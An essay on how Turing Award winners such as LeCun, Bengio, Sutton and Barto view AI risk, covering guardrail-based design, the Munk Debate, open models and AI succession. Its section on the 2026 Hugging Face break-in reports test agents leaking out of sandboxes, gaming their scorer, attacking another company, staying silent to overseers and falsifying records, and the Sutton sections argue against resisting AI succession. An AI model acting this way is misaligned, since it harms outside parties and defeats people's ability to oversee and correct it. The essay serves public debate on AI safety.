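LeCun has since described how he would build a safe machine, most fully in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* and in later talks on what he calls objective-driven AI. The system estimates the state of its surroundings, and its world model predicts what each possible plan would lead to. It then scores the predicted results and picks the plan that best meets its objective without breaking a guardrail. After acting, it observes what happened and plans again.

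In simplified form, the system solves this problem:

choose the plan a that minimises T(M(s, a)), provided that G(M(s, a)) ≤ L for every guardrail

Here, s is the current state and M(s, a) is the result the world model predicts. T measures how far that result falls short of the objective, G measures the harm that a guardrail is meant to limit, and L is the most harm the guardrail allows.

Suppose a robot can fetch coffee by two routes. Squeezing past a child takes 20 seconds and has a 5 percent chance of knocking the child over. Going round the table takes 35 seconds and has a 0.1 percent chance. A guardrail that allows at most a 1 percent chance rules out the faster route, no matter how much the owner wants coffee. An ordinary language model has no such explicit check. Its developers train it to behave well and hope the training carries over to new situations.

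The guardrail protects the child only if it covers the right harm and the prediction is accurate. If the designers thought of collisions but not of scalds, the robot could choose a route where it was likely to spill the coffee. If the world model underestimated the chance of a collision, the robot could take the shorter route because the predicted risk satisfied the guardrail. A more capable planner could make this worse, because it would search through more plans and have more chances to find one whose harm the model had missed.

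LeCun expects mistakes and wants people to be able to correct them. In 2019 he argued that this would be much easier with machines than with people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while schools and laws can only influence a person from outside. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so people could teach a machine good behaviour by interacting with it. If machines became clever enough to get around their objectives, he thought equally powerful AI could set those objectives.

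Bengio objected that AI systems trained to judge other systems tend to be biased, and that optimising against a fixed judge doesn't work. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximising clicks after it saw the side effects. Russell cited this as an example of a capable company giving a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun considered it an ordinary case of finding a fault and fixing it.

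Both are right about Facebook, which chose a bad objective for its recommendation system but could correct it because the system did not plan ahead to prevent the correction. A system of the kind LeCun proposes does plan ahead, so it would need a guardrail that reliably stopped it from interfering with changes to its objective. This is Russell's off-switch problem. LeCun's design gives engineers a clear place to put such a guardrail, but they still have to work out how to build it.

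### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a difficult hacking test. It meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks.

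LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incident was "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do, but that the sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed".

LeCun has a good case about the sandboxes. The agents communicated through a shared system for installing software, which was not designed to keep its users apart. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security researchers thought the attack was noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

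The other half of his reply is harder to accept. OpenAI asked the agents to complete hacking tasks, not to attack another company. METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. LeCun may have meant that the agents were pursuing a high score, as their training had taught them to. If so, the incident fits Russell's argument, in which a system given a harmless goal does harm because that helps it reach the goal.

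The agents showed no sign of the survival instinct that LeCun says AI lacks. Some joined experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, wrote in a summary of the findings that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automated scorer. This supports LeCun's claim that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. But 700 agents attacked a company without having that wish, so its absence provides little protection.

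The incident tested LeCun's assumption that developers of powerful AI would have the sense to include proper safeguards, though it did not test his own design, because the agents were based on language models. In 2019 he said developers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" not to include such safeguards. In 2026 he said many AI laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini noted that an OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint that week, but gave it as one of the main reasons AI may do great harm.

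### Learning from accidents

LeCun responds to evidence of bad engineering by arguing that engineering improves. In 2019, for example, he wrote that early jetliners lost wings. In Seoul he said that AI development with proper safety standards would be safer than building jets. He also argued that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate humanity.

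Bengio had already raised the main difficulty with LeCun's argument in 2019. As systems become more powerful, they get better at exploiting mistakes in their objectives, and each mistake does more damage, which leaves less time to react. Engineers can redesign a jetliner after a fatal crash, but nobody would be left to fix an AI system that had caused human extinction.

Events in the summer of 2026 partly supported both men. OpenAI slowed the development of its most advanced models after the break-in and began to strengthen its safeguards, which is how LeCun says safety improves. But OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The agents went on to compromise more of the company's systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not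 notice the break-in for several days.

An accident of this kind may also be harder to investigate than a plane crash. METR had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. And the agents under investigation had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records METR examined, though the falsifications it found were small tests.

### The Munk Debate

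LeCun and Bengio debated each other on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute spoke for it. LeCun spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how AI and human thinking differ.

| | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
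| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the side that gains votes wins. But according to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), the voting system failed and the organisers collected the second vote by email. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied, so the three-point change may mean nothing. Almost two-thirds of those who voted still supported the motion.

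According to von Wendt's account, which openly favours the losing side, LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about a good deal. Mitchell thought AI would remain less capable than people for a long time. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, though important elements were still missing. He thought people would make it docile, and that it was about as unlikely to wipe out humanity as an asteroid was. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million and the AI risk above 10 percent. By that measure, his and LeCun's estimates of the AI risk differed by a factor of at least ten million, and neither had a calculation to support his estimate.

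### Open models and the power of a few companies

LeCun thinks the fear of extinction is itself dangerous, because governments may respond with rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. In October 2023 he told Tegmark on X that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. If they succeeded, he wrote, a small number of companies would control AI. He favours open models, whose weights anyone can download, study and adapt.

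Hinton and Bengio also worry about concentrated power. In the 2019 exchange, Bengio wanted to prevent any person, company or AI system from having too much of it. But he also asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed. Open models make that guarantee harder, because users can sometimes remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. Hinton has compared releasing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons in a shop.

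LeCun argued at the Munk Debate that well-meaning people would have better AI than criminals. His argument is plausible if defenders can use the same models and repair weaknesses as fast as attackers find them. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where a good defence might take years to develop.

In 2024, Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. LeCun opposed it because he thought it would regulate research and development instead of products. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

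The Hugging Face attack revived the argument about open models. Perrigo reported that safety advocates feared what would happen when open models, then three to six months behind, caught up with the models that carried out the attack. Dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open AI tools for cyber defence, and many of them urged the US government not to ban open models. The models behind the attack were closed, so keeping weights secret had not prevented it. But OpenAI could stop running its own agents, which a developer cannot do with an open model once other people have copies.

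Concentrated power could be a serious danger even if extinction were also a real risk, so LeCun's case for openness depends on his other claims. If he is wrong about how easily people can control advanced AI, giving everyone a copy is much harder to defend.

### LeCun since leaving Meta

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). The company is based in Paris and aims to sell these models to industry (Constantin, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, 2026).

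LeCun now has a large financial interest in language models being a dead end. That doesn't explain why he came to think so, since he was already saying it when Meta was investing heavily in them. He has also continued to dismiss the risks since leaving Meta, which weakens the suspicion that he did so to suit his employer. His new approach is still unproven. Tech Times reported that papers from his circle in May 2026 gave theoretical support to his way of training world models, but also showed that current world models are brittle.

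LeCun does not appear to have changed his estimate of the risk. He told Forlini in October 2026 that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and in Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction. He has become harsher about people who disagree, calling Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded" and effective altruism, a philosophical movement with many followers in AI safety, "super toxic".

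LeCun's reasons have changed more than his conclusion. In 2019 he argued that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that systems could only carry out what they had learned. He wrote that people debating the risk were "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine. In 2026, when asked about autonomous agents that had broken into another company, he blamed the people who built the sandboxes.

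## Machines as successors, and the dangers of careless use

LeCun expects people to stay in charge of the machines they build. Some of the first AI researchers to win the Turing Award expected machines to match people at every kind of work, and one of them, Marvin Minsky, thought robots would inherit the earth. Richard Sutton now argues for AI succession, the idea that AI will take over from us as the leading form of intelligence and that we should not resist. Andrew Barto, who once taught Sutton and shared the 2024 award with him, worries that companies release AI before they have made it safe.

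### What the early pioneers expected

Herbert Simon, who shared the 1975 award, predicted in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. He was badly wrong about the date. He was not giving a warning. He treated automation mainly as an economic change and did not expect it to cause mass unemployment.

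The best-known forecast attributed to Minsky, who won in 1969, appeared in Life magazine in November 1970. The magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. He later said he had been misquoted.

His own writing is more reliable. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) predicted that people would turn themselves into machines a piece at a time. Surgeons already replaced worn-out organs, and he thought that nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would eventually let people replace every part of the brain. He wanted this partly because brains learn slowly. From the results of memory experiments, he calculated that someone who studied 12 hours a day for 100 years would retain about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. He thought an artificial mind might think a million times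 faster than ours, so half a minute would seem like a year.

Minsky called these successors "mind-children", a term he borrowed from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and saw no sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them". Nobody has to die in his version of succession, because the machines are partly the same people with better parts. He also asked who should decide what the mind-children would be like, but did not answer.

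John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and won the award in 1971, also thought machines could reach human level, but he was more careful about dates. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a Q&A on his website, he wrote that reaching human level would probably require fundamental new ideas, so nobody could say when it would happen. In *Making Robots Conscious of Their Mental States*, he argued that robots would not acquire human-like emotions unless designers deliberately added them, and he advised against doing so. In 2019, LeCun made a similar point about the survival instinct.

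### Why Sutton thinks succession is inevitable

In a 2015 talk, Sutton asked his audience to suppose that everything failed and AI killed us all, then asked whether it would be so bad if humans were "not the final form of intelligent life in the universe." In a July 2023 talk on AI succession, he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession." Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes both talks.

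He gave the argument in four steps in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

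Sutton concludes that power will pass either to AI or to people who have used AI to augment themselves. The second possibility is close to what Minsky hoped for, so even if all four steps are right, they don't imply that humans will disappear.

Hinton and Bengio would accept much of this, and the fourth step is roughly what they fear. Sutton is less sure than they are that AI will reach human level soon. According to BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, he put the chance of human-like AI at 25 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2040. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that it might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, as Hu reported.

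The first step is weaker than it looks, because countries can agree to limit a technology without sharing a government or a view of how to run the world. In 1972, for example, they agreed to ban biological weapons. The Soviet Union secretly broke that ban for years, which is the kind of thing Sutton has in mind, but this shows only that such agreements are fragile, not that they are impossible.

The fourth step also needs more support. The cleverest people rarely run countries, since power also depends on money, armies, laws and loyalty. A superintelligence might be good at acquiring all of these, but its advantage over people would have to be far larger than any gap in ability between people. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that when Sutton spoke in Toronto in June 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, told him that history contained virtually no cases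 of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. But humans have wiped out many other species, usually without intending to, so history is less reassuring than Agüera y Arcas suggested.

Sutton's advice not to resist succession is also hard to reconcile with his forecast that it is inevitable. If nothing can prevent succession, there is little reason to ask people not to resist it, and if resistance could delay or redirect it, then it is not inevitable in the sense his argument needs. According to Rifat, one point of agreement in Toronto was that technology can seem to follow a fixed path when individual decisions still matter.

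### From "inevitable" to "welcome"

Even if succession were certain, that would not be a reason to welcome it. Everyone will die, and few people conclude that death is good. Sutton accepts that whether succession will happen and whether it is good are separate questions. He told Patel that it could have bad outcomes as well as good ones, and then gave separate reasons for thinking positively about it.

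One argument is that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so building an intelligent machine would be a great success for science. Another takes what Sutton calls the point of view of the universe. He describes four great stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People have children, for instance, without knowing how their children's intelligence works. Sutton thinks designers will understand the minds they build, so they can improve them faster and in more ways.

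This might show that the change is important, but an important stage in the history of the universe can also be terrible, as an asteroid strike that ended all life on Earth would be. Sutton's contrast between replicated and designed minds is also too sharp for today's AI, because developers choose how a system learns and then struggle to find out what it has learned. His own plans don't obviously remove this difficulty. Hu reports that in Sutton's proposed design, OaK, the AI would set its own subproblems and learn skills for solving them. These subproblems are not necessarily dangerous sub-goals, but people would have deliberately given up choosing them.

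Sutton's remaining reason is that we can choose whether to regard AI systems as our offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified. He told Jacobin for its article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that "biological extinction, that's not the point", since our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans."

People can choose how to regard AI, but their choice cannot make an AI system conscious. If advanced AI had no experiences, a world with only machines in it would contain nobody to enjoy what the machines had achieved. Sutton's hope depends on whether the machines would be conscious and what goals they would have.

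### What if the successors have none of our values?

Patel agreed with all four steps but still objected. He said the Nazis were human, and being related to them would not make anyone comfortable giving them power. He added that someone in tsarist Russia might have wanted change, but would have been wise to ask what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks.

Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls governments or atom bombs. He is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". He warned against feeling that being here first entitles us to control the future. He thinks people should work on goals closer to home, such as their own lives and families, because trying to decide how the whole future should go will lead to conflict.

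This is a fair objection to anyone with a detailed plan for the next thousand years. But a parent who wants to stay alive and wants the children to live too has the kind of local goal Sutton approves of, and a hostile successor would defeat it. The outcome also matters no less to people who can't influence it, just as nuclear war matters to people even though most of them can't prevent it.

Patel then suggested treating AI as parents treat their children. Parents don't plan a child's whole career, but they try to teach the child to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Patel thought not, but said that this doesn't stop anyone from giving children a good education. Sutton conceded that teaching general principles could make good outcomes more likely, and added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people."

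The most important part of Sutton's reply is his condition that succession be voluntary. People would then have to be able to refuse it and to stop an AI system that went ahead anyway. Hinton and Bengio want to preserve the same ability. Sutton has not explained how people would keep it once the most intelligent agents had gained most of the power.

In his positive picture, many kinds of agent live together. In Toronto he argued that people manage to cooperate despite having different goals, and that some AI systems, though not self-driving cars, for example, could do so too, more like citizens than tools. He also thought it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. At a forum in Heidelberg in September 2025, he compared a good society to a coral reef or a jungle, where many forces compete and none dominates completely, according to BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton*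 (2025). The lack of a dominant force does not protect a reef's weaker animals, which are often eaten.

### Sutton's opposition to AI safety rules

The same dislike of domination leads Sutton to oppose regulation. In Heidelberg he said it was "far too early" for rules on AI. At the National University of Singapore that June, he had said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". He thinks governments would abuse such control. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) also reports that he called the development of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good". Three months later, he defended a weaker claim to Patel.

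In Shanghai in September 2025, he went further and said that fear of AI was "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some companies may well gain from rules that burden their rivals, as LeCun also argues. That would explain why a company exaggerated a danger, but not why Bengio, who runs a nonprofit, believes in it. Independent testing of AI models would not require a central authority over all AI, just as crash tests do not require one over all cars.

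Sutton's position has changed little since then, although his tone towards humans has been gentler in 2026. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) still describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and wants people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure." In July he left the programmer John Carmack's company to start his own, Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab aims to build AI that keeps learning from its own experience.

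In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an investor asked Sutton whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded. He said, "I don't think that's true at all", and predicted a more exciting world for them. He was talking to potential backers who had just said they didn't believe it either, so it would be unwise to read his answer as a retreat from his views on succession. In Shanghai the same month, he suggested that people might one day rebuild human minds digitally after death, according to China Daily. That would bring his view closer to Minsky's, in which the successors included the people they replaced.

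### What Barto and Sutton said when they won the award

The ACM (2025) announced Barto and Sutton's award on 5 March 2025. Barto gave most of the warning about AI companies that several news reports attributed to both men. He told the Financial Times that "releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice." He said engineers had learned to reduce the harm their technology might do, but he did not see AI companies doing the same. He also complained that the companies were "motivated by business incentives" rather than by research.

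Weatherbed wrote in *Latest Turing Award winners again warn of AI dangers* that both men compared this to "building a bridge and testing it by having people use it." heise's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments* attributes the comparison to Barto alone, which fits his other remarks about engineering. But heise also says both men criticised the race between companies, while quoting only Barto on it.

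Heise reports that Sutton dismissed OpenAI's talk of artificial general intelligence as hype and said that too much intelligence was not one of the world's problems. He told BetaKit that "the doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown." He mainly feared that people would blame AI for problems it had not caused. He saw a danger in people believing chatbots' false statements, but attributed this to gullibility. He said he would not work on military AI.

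Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) reported after a joint interview that both men thought current fears of AI were overblown, though they expected upheaval as society adjusted. Barto said AI could improve many aspects of life, "assuming sufficient caution is taken." His position is consistent with his signing the CAIS statement in 2023, since someone can think the public fears a risk too much and still want governments to work on it.

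Barto explained what caution would involve in a later interview with Brodsky, *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*. He said designers have to specify the reward carefully, or the system may find a solution they never imagined. He called making AI act on human values "a non-trivial problem" and admitted, "I don't have a prescription for it." He suggested that systems might need several reward signals instead of one, as different parts of the brain may have. He also saw no point in making human-level intelligence a goal, which separates him from Sutton more clearly than anything he said about safety.

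In September 2025 Barto repeated that such systems "can learn to do things you didn't expect", some of them harmful, according to the University of Michigan's *Winning the Nobel Prize of computing* (2025). His former laboratory now works on ways for users to flag dangerous behaviour and for algorithms to obey limits. Barto and Russell describe the same weakness in systems that maximise a reward, though Barto has not said that unexpected behaviour would end in loss of control.

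### Other laureates on misuse and trust

The remaining laureates have said less about AI risk. Much of what they have said is several years old and may not reflect what they think of today's agents.

Martin Hellman, who shared the 2015 award for his work on public-key cryptography, has spent decades warning about nuclear weapons. In his Turing lecture, published in 2017, he argued that humanity's physical power has outgrown its maturity. He has put the risk of nuclear war at roughly 1 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of nuclear war over an 80-year lifetime would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55 percent. Hellman signed the CAIS statement, but he does not seem to have published a similar estimate for AI or said how he thinks an AI catastrophe would happen.

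There is even less evidence of what Edward Feigenbaum, who shared the 1994 award, thinks about AI risk. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might overtake the United States in AI. That warning was about competition between countries, so it does not show what he thinks about losing control of AI.

Judea Pearl won the 2011 award for his work on probability and causal reasoning. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he was optimistic that people could build machines able to tell good from evil, and he thought many apocalyptic fears would fade once they had. Such a machine, he argued, would need a causal model of the world and of itself, so that it could consider what would have happened if it had acted differently. But a machine that understood the harm it had caused might still not care. Pearl later signed the MisAnthropic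 Statement, but his signature does not show whether he has become more worried about AI itself since the book.

Leslie Valiant, who won the 2010 award for his mathematical theory of learning, was also reassuring. In *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013) he wrote that living things are good at surviving because evolution selected them for it, and that people have no need to give robots the same ability. He saw no reason to expect intelligent machines to dominate us unless someone made them do so. The obvious objection is Russell's coffee robot, which would protect itself without any survival instinct. In *The Importance of Being Educable* (2024), Valiant worries more about people. He argues that humans are extraordinarily good at absorbing knowledge from others but have no comparable talent for checking whether it is true, which leaves them open to propaganda.

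Joseph Sifakis has written most directly about when to trust a machine. In *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?* (2019), he argued that it depends on how trustworthy the system is and how critical the task is. A wrong film recommendation does little harm, so an unreliable system will do. Driving a bus requires far stronger evidence that the system is trustworthy. Sifakis thinks such evidence is hard to get for systems based on machine learning, because engineers cannot verify them as they verify conventional software. For complex and critical tasks, he also requires that a system work well with its human operators. His test would have ruled out much of what companies now let AI agents do, whether or not the agents tried to escape control.

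Vint Cerf, who shared the 2004 award for designing the internet's basic protocols, made a similar point at a conference in California in February 2023. He urged investors not to put money into chatbots just because they were fashionable, since they were often wrong. He said that most of the problem was people, who had not changed in thousands of years, and that engineers like him had a responsibility to make the technology less harmful. He was more worried about chatbots giving bad medical advice than about chatbots writing bad stories.
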